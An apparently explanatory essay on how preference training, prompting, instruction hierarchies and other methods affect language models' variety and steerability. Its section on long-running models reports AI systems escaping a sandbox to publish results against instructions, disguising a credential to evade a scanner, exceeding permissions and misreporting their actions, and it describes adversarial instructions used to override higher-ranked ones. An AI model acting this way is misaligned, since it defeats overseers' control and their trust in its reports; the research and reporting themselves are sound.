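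The researchers estimate that labelling text for the channel would take about 50% as much computing as pretraining if a model read each text once. In their experiment it took only 5% to 10% of the computing budget because they reused each text nearly ten times. The model scored 35% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 39% for Pythia and 57% for Qwen2.5. The labels describe what a passage contains, not whether anyone approves of it. The experiment shows that training can protect a label from the surrounding text, but it did not test whether a label for good advice would produce good advice.

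### Labelling a trait to keep it out of the default

Developers can also train a model with a cue that they don't intend to use afterwards. In inoculation prompting, they use a system prompt to request an unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model on data that shows it. When they remove the prompt after training, the model mostly stops showing the trait.

Training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations too, an effect called emergent misalignment. In one experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on such code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt. When tested without that prompt, the model showed no emergent misalignment.

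Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch why this works. Training raises the trait to the level in the training data, so a cue that already produces most of the trait leaves little to learn. As an invented example, suppose the training answers always agree with the user's mistakes, and the model does so 20% of the time by default and 90% of the time when the prompt says "Agree with whatever the user believes." Training then has to raise agreement by 80 points without the cue but only 10 with it. If the same 10-point rise carries over to ordinary conversations, the default ends at about 30% instead of 100%.

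By this account, a cue that brings out the trait more strongly should better protect the model's default behaviour, and Wichers and colleagues found that it does. Developers can therefore compare how strongly different cues bring out the trait before training the model. If a cue also brings out the skill they want the model to learn, the model will learn less of that skill too.

Finding a strong cue can be hard. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to produce the unwanted trait at all, possibly because the original models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

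The model can also still show the trait. In the insecure-code experiment, the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. Prompts that merely mentioned code, including "You write secure code", also did so to some degree, so an innocent user could trigger it by accident.

Inoculation can be used alongside preference training and might well improve it. Raters slightly prefer responses that agree with them, which makes models sycophantic. Including a cue that asks for agreement during training could make some of that sycophancy depend on the cue, so the model is less sycophantic by default.

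### Noisy, unseen and lucky ratings

A label-trained model reproduces its raters' mistakes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* lists agreement rates from early RLHF studies of between 63% and 77%, some between raters and some between raters and researchers. Two raters who each misjudge one answer in six at random, and otherwise agree, would agree 72% of the time. In the three-answer example, that error rate would raise forum chatter under the label "good" from 4% of answers to about 10%. RLHF at β = 0.1 would still remove nearly all of the chatter, because optimisation strong enough to remove the care-home answer also removes the effects of rating errors, whereas a gentler method leaves more of both.

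Users can also request ratings that don't appear in the training data. If no training answer scored above 9, the model has seen no examples of "10 out of 10", and its response to that label depends on how it generalises. Combinations of labels are even more likely to lack examples. *HelpSteer* (2023), which applied the SteerLM method to Llama 2, used roughly 50,000 training examples and rated nine qualities from 0 to 4, which allows almost two million combinations. A model can often infer a sensible response from similar combinations, but users can't tell when it is doing this.

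Quark partly solves this problem by repeatedly having the model write new text under the top label and scoring it. With each round, the text that counts as "best" moves further from the original data, so Quark regains some of RLHF's ability to find better answers and to exploit the scorer.

Asking for the top score can also favour risky replies over reliably good ones. Suppose an honest correction of the daughter's mistake gets 8 out of 10 from every rater, while a flattering reply gets 10 from one rater in five and 5 from the rest. Only flattering replies score 10, so a model asked for a 10 will always flatter. RLHF on average scores would favour the honest reply, by 8 to 6, and so would a good-or-bad label with the threshold at 7. How well labels work can depend on where developers set the threshold.

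The same problem affects agents whenever their results depend on luck, since the highest returns in the data may come from reckless plans that happened to succeed. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), identifies a different problem, trajectory stitching, as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. A model that imitates recordings according to their total reward has trouble combining the good start of one recording with the good ending of another, because no single recording shows both. Both problems support Steiner's doubts about agents.

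### Training only on the best samples

Developers could instead drop the labels and train a model on highly rated answers alone. In theory, one round of this has the same result as the label "good", a split of 64%, 32% and 4% in the example. But if developers repeat this with the new model's highly rated answers, each round again multiplies every answer's share by its chance of a good rating. After ten rounds, the split is 91% to 9%, just as with RLHF at β = 0.1. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which imitated highly rated samples and gave very uniform answers, may have narrowed in this way, though OpenAI has published too little about its training to tell.

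In their toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues tested training only on the best of the five groups. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the variety of word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. They suspect the model overfitted to the small set of top texts. Training on all five groups, with the poor texts labelled as poor, avoided most of that loss.

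## What can prompts control in a fine-tuned model, and what do they fail to hold?

A prompt can bring back much of the variety that a fine-tuned model seems to have lost. It can also set the model's role, tone and subject, but its effect weakens as the conversation gets longer, and weakens much more when other text in the context contradicts it. Developers deal with such conflicts by training models to rank some instructions above others, so steering a chat model by context already depends on fine-tuning.

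### Asking for five answers with probabilities

Raters prefer familiar text, which encourages a model to tell its most conventional joke. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues try to get around this by changing the request. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of just one joke. To get less typical jokes, the user can add that every probability should be below 10%.

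The argument starts with a model that always gives the same output to a given prompt. If a user asks for a joke, it always tells the same one. If the user asks for five jokes, it always gives the same list, but a user who picks from it at random gets each joke a fifth of the time. If the list includes probabilities, the user can pick the likelier jokes more often and so reproduce an uneven distribution like the base model's. The proof establishes only that this is possible, and in practice the result depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are.

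In one test, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, then averaged the probabilities over ten trials. The averages were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). When they asked for one state at a time, the model mostly named a few states, such as California and Texas.

For creative writing, models gave 30 answers to each prompt, either one at a time or in six batches of five. Verbalized sampling made the poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning. People then rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

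| Task | One answer at a time | Lists of five | Lists of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, probably because a model avoids repeating jokes already in its context. For poems and stories, asking for a list alone helped little, and adding probabilities helped more.

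On factual questions with many right answers, asking for probabilities may not help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models to list as many answers as they could. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with a plain request, 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities, and 77.6% with the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities than without (93.8% against 92.4%), but it also did worse with the original prompt. Listing facts is much easier than varying a story, so these results don't contradict the ratings for stories. They do suggest that someone who wants several options should try a plain request for several first.

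### How much variety comes back

Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 at different stages of post-training. The base model scored 45.4%. When they asked for one poem at a time, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and to 10.8% after DPO, so SFT again caused the larger loss. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed around 30% at every stage. After DPO, verbalized sampling preserved about two-thirds of the base model's variety, compared with less than a quarter with direct requests for one poem.

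Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes made when a model is used can't undo the collapse in variety on their own. But the only such change they tested was removing the visible reasoning, which leaves the request the same. The Tülu scores show that changing the request can restore much of the variety.

Prompts do not seem able to restore all of the lost variety. A third of the Tülu model's variety did not return. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of fine-tuned models with the same layers from their base versions, which increased variety even when every model received the verbalized sampling prompt.

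At β = 0.1, a model that follows the exact RLHF solution mentions the care home to the daughter with the ageing mother about once in 59 answers. If she asked for five different pieces of advice, the first response would probably include it. But if the model puts "10%" next to the care home, this doesn't mean that one family in ten chooses one, or that it has a one in ten chance of suiting her mother.

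There are good reasons to distrust the probabilities a model states. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that models' stated confidence is often too high, mostly between 80% and 100%, and usually a multiple of 5. Asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one, made its stated confidence more accurate on two sets of questions and less accurate on a third. Zhang and colleagues checked their probabilities against closed lists, such as states, countries and programming languages, but there is no comparable list for advice to families.

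The technique also costs more, because someone who wants one story has to pay for five and wait for them. Smaller models gain less variety from it and lose more quality, perhaps because the combined task of writing, listing and estimating is harder for them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller models from the same families.

Generating extra answers is easier to justify when all of them are useful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 maths problems and fine-tuned three small models on them, then did the same with problems from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without this training, the models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests. Training on problems written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems written with verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. Problems from plain lists of five gave 34.3%, so asking for a list accounted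 for much of the gain here too.

In simulated conversations where one person asks another to donate to a children's charity, verbalized sampling brought the range of donations closer to that of real people. GPT-4.1 with this prompt did as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the real conversations. The simulated donors still used more complex language than real ones.

### Role, tone and permitted topics

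Organisations that build a service on a chat model mostly steer it through the system prompt. A carers' charity might write: "You answer questions for a carers' helpline. Be warm and brief. Discuss home help, benefits and residential care, but don't recommend a particular care home or advise on medicines." This sets a role, a tone and a range of topics, and the charity can change any of them in a minute.

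The model's developer has usually written a much longer specification of how the model should behave for everyone. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, separates rules that no customer can override from defaults that customers and users may change. Developers mostly use such a document to guide training, so it shapes behavior through the model's weights. The charity's prompt fills in what the specification leaves open.

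Chat models are good at adopting a stated role or viewpoint for a single answer, as the seven commercial models did with the ideologies that Bućan and colleagues described. But a helpline needs the model to follow its instructions for an hour. It also needs the model to follow some instructions more reliably than others, because an occasional cold reply does little damage, while one wrong dose could do a great deal.

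### Over a long conversation

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models keep following a user's instructions over many turns, using instructions from real conversations and simulated users with different personas. Even with a single instruction, accuracy fell steadily as the conversation grew longer, by more than 11% in some cases. With several instructions at once, it fell by more than 40%.

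The more instructions a reply has to satisfy, the less likely it is to satisfy them all, especially late in a conversation. Suppose the charity has four rules, and the model obeys each of them independently in 97% of its early replies and 90% of its late ones. The share of replies that obey all four then falls from 89% to 66%. Cutting the prompt down to the rules that matter can therefore help.

*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested models on developing ideas over several turns and found that they could restate their constraints correctly while breaking them. Losing track of an instruction thousands of tokens back therefore doesn't fully explain why a model breaks it. A model that can repeat "don't advise on medicines" when asked still has access to the rule, so a larger context window wouldn't fix the problem.

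The decline may not go on for ever. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models' replies moved away from the user's original goal, and found that the drift levelled off. A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. If each turn adds 2 units of drift and the model corrects a tenth of the total, drift settles at 20 units, where the correction equals the addition. If a reminder makes the model correct a fifth instead, drift settles at 10.

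Reminders lowered the level of drift in the paper's experiments. They are easy to add, and a helpline could repeat its most important rule every few turns without the user seeing it. But even a stable level of drift may be too high for a rule about medicines, and *SEQUOR* suggests that adherence to instructions can keep falling through long conversations before it levels off, if it levels off at all.

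### When instructions conflict

Anyone who can write into the context can steer the model. A caller to the helpline may ask outright for a dose, so that the user's message conflicts with the charity's. If the model can look things up, web pages and files also enter its context, and they may contain instructions too.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) measured the effect on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, using the part of the IHEval benchmark in which instructions come from the system prompt, the user and tool outputs. The instructions agree in some tests and conflict in others, where the model should follow the higher-ranking one.

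| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Instructions agree | Instructions conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 72.2% | 4.4% |
| Reasoning first | 84.0% | 26.6% |
| Reasoning first, with the ranking stated in the prompt | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| After training on conflicts | 84.2% | 38.7% |

The model could carry out the tasks, since it did so most of the time when nothing contradicted the instruction. Telling it which source to obey improved the result by about 7 percentage points. Training added about 5 more, even though the training examples contained no tool output. The final figure is still poor, but this is a small model, and we can infer little from the table about how the largest commercial models would do.

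*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews other studies and finds the same pattern. Performance drops sharply when instructions conflict, and stating in the prompt which instructions take priority helps little. This complicates steering by context, because a sentence such as "obey the system message before the user" is only more text. Something must make the model give that sentence more weight than the text that contradicts it.

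### A ranking that comes from training

Developers train models to prioritize some instructions over others. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) credits the idea of an instruction hierarchy to Wallace and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024. In their version, the system prompt ranks above the user's messages, which rank above the output of tools. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to follow such a ranking, adds a level for the developer between the system and the user.

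*IH-Challenge* defines the correct behaviour with sets. Each instruction allows some replies and rules out others. Starting from the highest rank, the model should take the replies still allowed, B, and the replies that the next instruction allows, C, and apply this rule:

if B and C have replies in common, keep only those; otherwise keep B and ignore the instruction

Suppose the developer's message says to reply in English, and a user asks for a reply in Welsh of fewer than 100 words. The model should ignore the request for Welsh because it conflicts with the developer's instruction, but it should follow the word limit because an English reply can meet it.

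This works only if the two requests count as separate instructions. If they counted as one, the model would have to ignore the word limit along with the request for Welsh. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction as the smallest unit of command that influences the model's behaviour, so the two requests would count as separate.

Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't teach this rule, so *IH-Challenge* uses reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Throughout training, a second model writes new lower-ranking instructions designed to make the first model break the higher-ranking ones. According to *Seeing Through Conflicts*, this improved GPT-5-mini on a range of tests in which attackers try to override its instructions.

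Preference pairs can also teach a model to rank system instructions above user instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) starts with two instructions for processing a text, such as putting it in capitals and reversing the order of its words. A short Python program for each instruction produces the two answers. If the system message asks for capitals and the user asks for reversal, the answer in capitals is preferred. The method then swaps the two instructions to make a second pair, in which the reversed text is preferred.

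A model that always favored capitals would get one of these pairs right and the other wrong. Only the rank of the message predicts the preferred answer in both, so the model has to learn rank. The training has the same form as DPO, though no human rater is involved. Preference-based fine-tuning can therefore help make a prompt effective.

Because training fixes the roles, it also limits who can have authority. If the daughter, her brother and a district nurse all write to the same assistant about the mother's care, the family may want the nurse's instructions to outrank the others' on medical matters, but all three have the same user role. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy* identifies this as a bottleneck for agents, which take instructions from many more sources than the standard roles provide for. The family can state its own ranking in the prompt, but the IHEval results give little reason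 to rely on that.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

When a prompt should apply to every conversation, a developer can train the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. Askell and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 for their 14 invented conversations and called it context distillation. A copy of the model reads the prompt and then a question, x. The model in training reads only the question, and training reduces

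KL( p(y | prompt, x) ‖ p_trained(y | x) )

Context distillation trains a model to match the prompted model's whole distribution of answers, rather than the single target answer per question used in SFT. If the prompted model recommends a care home in 30% of its answers, the trained model should too.

The most obvious benefit of distillation is that it saves money, about $690 per million requests at the invented prices used earlier for Askell and colleagues' prompt, even if the prompt were cached. It would also free the context the prompt occupied. Trained-in behaviour doesn't depend on text that gets further back as the conversation grows, though it may still not last.

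A developer who uses context distillation gives up the main advantage of a prompt, which is that it's easy to read and change. A charity that wants to add a topic has to retrain the model, and a user can't see or edit what the weights contain. Context distillation therefore suits manners, which hardly anybody wants to change, better than a family's view of duty.

In context distillation, a prompt shapes the target answers but is left out of the trained model's input, so the behaviour becomes part of the model's default. Inoculation prompting has the opposite effect, because it ties an unwanted trait to a cue.

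### Changing a model's activations

Between prompts and training lies a third way to direct a model, which is to alter its internal activations while it writes. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. In activation steering, a researcher runs the model on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't, and subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The result is a direction, v. While the model writes, a program replaces each activation h at a chosen layer with

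h + c · v

where c sets the strength. A small c may do nothing noticeable, and a large one makes the text incoherent. The weights stay as they were, and so does the prompt.

Prompts do better at most ordinary steering. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested how well different methods could make two Gemma 2 models express a requested concept. Prompting worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Activation methods were more useful for detecting whether a text contained a concept.

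The gains in variety from activation steering are small as well. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) asked six models to name words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. Activation steering reduced a model's repetition by 6.6% in sentence-long answers and by 3.0% in paragraph-long ones. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method, raised variety by at least 60% on its own measure. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the prompt seems to have had a much larger effect.

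A possible advantage of an activation method is that later text can't simply outweigh it the way it can outweigh a prompt. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 paper by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, used activations to make chat models more stable. The researchers had models play many characters and compared the activations. The characters differed mainly in how close they were to the model's usual assistant persona.

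The models drifted from that persona in some kinds of conversation, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. A daughter who writes to a chatbot every night about her mother's decline might well be one of those vulnerable users. The researchers found that keeping the activations within their normal range along this one direction made the models behave more consistently. This method changes the activations only when the model has drifted, so it should disturb ordinary replies very little.

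This protects a default that training already produced, but it doesn't help a user who wants a different one. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a charity that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

### Models that keep trying

An instruction has to hold for much longer when a model works alone for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal trial of such a model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

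In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them to a public GitHub page. Its sandbox, which was meant to prevent outside access, blocked the submission, so the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea and used it.

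In this case, instructions from two sources conflicted. Under a ranking like the one in *IH-Challenge*, an instruction from the people who set the task should override text that the model finds while doing it. OpenAI doesn't report why the model chose as it did.

The company adds that earlier models had given up on the public submission when they couldn't find a way out of the sandbox. Those models may not have been more obedient, since they might have broken the same instruction if they had been able to. Testing a prompt on a less persistent model could therefore make the prompt look more reliable than it is.

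In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it, it disguised a credential and wrote in its comments that it did so to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept the model within its limits for longer.

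When OpenAI restored access, it supplemented training with a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence does not. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

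Two months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the same kind of failure. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Inaccurate accounts make it harder to catch the model exceeding its permissions, since a user who sets a limit often has only the model's report to show whether it kept to it.

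NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in safety and alignment work. The July case suggests one possible form of it, in which training a model to persist also makes it persist against its instructions, but the public accounts give too little detail to confirm this. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations but doesn't name them.

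Neither case is evidence that prompts fail where preference training succeeds, or the reverse, because OpenAI had both trained and instructed the two models, and they still exceeded their limits. Further training helped with the July model, but OpenAI still wanted a monitor that could stop the model.

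## Can preference training be changed to keep variety and steerability?

Changes to preference training can keep more of a model's variety, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It is less clear whether they keep a model steerable, because researchers have mostly measured variety and quality. The best evidence on steerability comes from Spectrum Tuning, a way of fine-tuning base models that doesn't optimise for preferences.

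A developer could also train more gently, by raising β or stopping earlier. Dierking and colleagues object that this also weakens training's useful effects. Developers need a way to remove bad answers while keeping good ones that fewer raters chose.

### A bonus for rare good answers

In the earlier maths example, ordinary RLHF left correct solutions by algebra nine times as common as those by geometry, although both earned the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues correct such imbalances by raising the reward of the rarer answer. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold for what counts as a good answer. The good answer that the reference model finds most likely, z, becomes the anchor, and every good answer y then earns

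r(x, z) + β · log[π_ref(z | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward.

The new reward cancels π_ref(y | x) out of the exact solution, leaving π_ref(z | x) · exp(r(x, z)/β). This is the same for every good answer, so all good answers become equally likely. In the maths example at β = 0.1, geometry gets a bonus of about 0.22, just enough to make it as likely as algebra.

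The method adds two lines to a standard training algorithm and needs no separate measure of variety. It picks the anchor from the good answers in each sampled batch. When the reward has no natural cut-off, as with a learned reward model, developers can set the threshold so that a fixed top share of the batch counts as good.

In simulations, MARA spread probability evenly over the good answers with either direction of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues also report that it increased variety without reducing quality in a model that designs molecules and on language tasks with both checkable and learned rewards. But the chat models they tested had only 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The test on real users' requests was also easy, because ordinary training had hardly reduced the number of distinct kinds of answer.

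For advice, the result depends heavily on the threshold. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split between taking the mother in and a care home, MARA makes the split 50/50 if both options clear the threshold, whatever the size of the majority. If only taking her in clears it, the care home stays at 2%, as under ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1.

MARA also removes a safeguard against strange texts that the reward model overrates. Above the threshold, a text's probability under the reference model no longer affects how likely it is after training, so such a text becomes as likely as any sensible answer.

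*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a similar fix, inverse probability scaling, which gives rarer outcomes more weight. Another, *Beyond Mode Collapse*, builds a target distribution over a group of sampled solutions and trains the model to match it, using an approximation to the forward KL. It attributes collapse to the reverse KL, an explanation that GX-Chen and colleagues dispute. The method could still work if they are right, because their objection concerns a forward KL penalty added to a reward. Minimising the forward KL to a fixed target is a different procedure, equivalent to supervised training on samples from that target.

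### A separate weight for variety

Slocum and colleagues separate the KL penalty's two terms, for variety and for closeness to the reference model, and give each its own weight. Their method, soft preference learning, maximises

average r(x, y) + α · (entropy of π) + β · (average of log π_ref(y | x) over π's answers)

Ordinary RLHF is the case where α equals β. The best model is now

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

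so α alone determines how strongly training magnifies a gap in reward. In the 60/40 example, taking the mother in gets 98% of the answers at α = 0.1, 88% at α = 0.2 and 60% at α = 1. At α = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split, even if β stays at 0.1.

The formula amounts to raising the ordinary RLHF model's probability for each whole answer to the power β/α and rescaling. The ratio α/β therefore works like a temperature for complete answers, the reverse of the sharpening in power sampling. Unlike ordinary temperature, it keeps complete answers in the same order of probability. Soft preference learning also has a version that needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, with a loss much like DPO's:

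loss = −log σ( α · log[π(A | x) / π(B | x)] − β · log[π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x)] )

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and drew 16 answers to each of 500 requests. They compared three measures of variety with three of quality. In all nine pairings, their method kept more quality at the same level of variety than DPO with a raised temperature. In six of the nine, it also beat every other sampling method they tried. Two of the variety measures and one of the quality measures relied on GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

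The models also wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model often named its doctor Amelia, and at a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of computer code. With α set to twice β, soft preference learning gave more varied names and relatives with far less damage to the text.

More variety helped on the hardest school maths problems. With 128 attempts at each problem, the new method beat DPO by 10%, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The new method also made the model's confidence more accurate on multiple-choice questions, with about the same number of correct answers.

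Matching the raters exactly reduced the quality of the answers too much. Slocum and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 1.1 and got the best results between ordinary DPO and α = 1. They suspect that random errors in the ratings are partly responsible for the decline. The formula may also be partly responsible. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reference model's probability counts only to the power 0.1, so a garbled text that is 10^20 times less likely than a sensible one under the reference model ends up only 100 times less likely if both earn the same reward. Avoiding garbled text then depends almost entirely on the reward model. In the experiments, quality declined gradually, and the answers never became mostly nonsense.

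The same α applies to every request, so a developer who uses it to preserve disagreement about care homes also preserves raters' mistakes about medicines.

### A target for each viewpoint

Dierking and colleagues therefore set the mix of viewpoints directly, and only for questions where they want one. A developer specifies q, the share of answers that should express each viewpoint, and training maximises

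average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p_π ‖ q)

where p_π is the model's actual mix of viewpoints and λ is the weight of the new penalty.

They prove that the new penalty changes only how often each viewpoint appears. Within a viewpoint, the answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them:

π*(y | x) = π_RLHF(y | x) · p*(s) / p_RLHF(s)

Here s is the viewpoint that answer y expresses, p_RLHF is the mix of viewpoints under ordinary RLHF, and p* is the new mix. If the ordinary RLHF model recommends the care home in 2% of its answers and the new mix requires 40%, every answer that recommends it becomes 20 times as likely. A clear, kind recommendation is still more likely than a curt one by the same factor as before.

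The proof starts from the fact that any departure from the best RLHF model lowers the ordinary objective by β times the divergence from that model. This divergence has two parts, one from changing the mix of viewpoints and one from changing the relative probabilities of answers within each viewpoint. The new penalty depends only on the mix. Changing the probabilities within a viewpoint would therefore lower the ordinary objective without bringing the mix closer to the target, so they stay the same in the best model under the new objective.

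A second theorem gives the mix itself:

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) · q(s)^a, with a = λ/(λ + β)

If the target split is 60/40 and RLHF produces 98/2, the care home gets about 10% of the answers when λ equals β and about 32% when λ is nine times β. Dierking and colleagues also show that if λ stays fixed while β shrinks towards zero, every viewpoint in the target keeps some share, though that share can be tiny. In the example, with a reward gap of 0.41 between the best answers on each side, the care home would keep about 31% at λ = 1 but only 1% at λ = 0.1.

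In the practical version, stance-distribution matching, an AI judge (GPT-5.6-Luna) first decides whether a question bears on the chosen dimension of values, then places each answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides. The program keeps a running tally of recent scores. It raises an answer's reward if its position is rarer than the target requires and lowers the reward if the position is too common.

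The theorems don't cover this version, because it matches the mix across all relevant questions together. Measuring the mix for each question separately would need many answers per question. Dierking and colleagues also consider the overall mix the more natural target, since users don't need the model to change its view each time they repeat a question. But a model could meet a 60/40 target by advising every family that asks about an ageing parent to take the parent in, as long as it leaned the other way on enough other questions.

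Two training runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tested the method. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target mix for another dimension.

| Dimension with a target | Default answers on the rewarded side, start to end | Divergence from the target mix, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to authority | 43% to 97% | 0.58 to 0.24 |
| Individualism | 82% to 91% | 1.12 to 0.67 |

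Training raised the reward on one dimension and moved the other towards its target, but neither run came very close to its target. In the second run, the two aims conflicted because many questions involved both dimensions. Most of that run's improvement came from the model giving fewer neutral answers. The same judge guided the training and scored the results, so a better score may partly mean that the model learned what this judge rewards. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability. They propose combining it with recognition tuning, which restored steerability in their earlier experiments.

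### Training on many answers instead of one

Developers can also preserve variety by changing the data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) reviews several ways to do this. DivPO keeps good but rare answers when it selects the data for preference training. Another method gives unique answers more weight, and *Creative Preference Optimization* rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. These methods can only preserve answers that were already among the candidates. Song lists verbalized sampling as a way to get more varied candidates.

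Spectrum Tuning, by Sorensen and colleagues, goes further and replaces preference optimisation with a form of SFT that starts from a base model. Ordinary SFT usually gives the model one target answer per request. In Spectrum Tuning, each training text has a description followed, in random order, by many outputs that fit it, such as one person's survey answers or a series of poems in the same form. The model learns to predict only the outputs.

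Suppose that a description refers to the adults of some country, and 60% of the outputs say they would take an ageing parent in. If the model gives that answer a probability of p, its average loss is

−0.6 · log p − 0.4 · log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when p is 0.6, and rises to 1.58 when p is 0.98, so training pushes the model towards the real proportions. The model predicts the first output from the description alone and each later output from the description and the outputs before it, so it practises being steered by examples. In a fifth of the texts, the program drops the description so that the model has to rely on the examples. Training goes through the data only once, because repetition would encourage the model to memorise particular outputs.

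Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to Gemma, Qwen and Llama base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, then tested them on data from sources held out of training. On multiple-choice tasks that require steering, the tuned models' accuracy was not clearly different from the base models' in 10 of 15 comparisons, higher in 3 and lower in 2. Their loss was lower in 14 of the 15, so their confidence was better calibrated. When a prompt described a population, the tuned models' answers were closer to the true distribution than the base models' in 10 of 21 comparisons and further away in one.

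The gain was clearest when the prompt contained a description but no examples. The researchers sampled 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks and counted those that were valid and distinct.

| Model | After Spectrum Tuning | Better of the base and instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 40.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 32.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37.4 | 24.0 |

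A program checked these outputs. In a further test, people judged Gemma's answers to ordinary chat requests. Spectrum Tuning produced more answers that were both usable and distinct on one of two sets of requests. On the other set it did no better than the base model, and it often failed to meet requirements such as answering in five words.

On standard benchmarks, the tuned models performed about as well as their base models and generally worse than the instruction-tuned versions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best chat answer may fundamentally conflict with variety and steerability. If so, developers might need separate models for the two purposes, or a way to combine them during use.

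Another test is more encouraging for repairing existing chat models. Applying Spectrum Tuning to models that had already been through ordinary instruction tuning raised the average number of valid, distinct outputs from 11.7 to 33.4, nearly as many as when starting from base models. The models' answers also matched described populations just as well. The comparison doesn't show how well these models still worked as assistants.

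### Weights in the prompt

Preference training can also be combined with steering by context. Developers can train one model on several rewards, and a user can then say in the prompt how much each should count. Raters' judgements still shape the model.

Rewards-in-Context, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024, writes an answer's scores on several rewards into the prompt and uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to produce answers with those scores. This is similar to SteerLM's use of quality labels. The same year, Wang and colleagues proposed conditional language policies, which are models trained under many weightings of the rewards. The user's weighting can go in the prompt or determine how several sets of trained parameters are mixed.

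If w is the weight on independence and 1 − w the weight on safety, the exact solution for a model trained with reinforcement learning becomes

π_w(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( [w · r_independence(x, y) + (1 − w) · r_safety(x, y)] / β )

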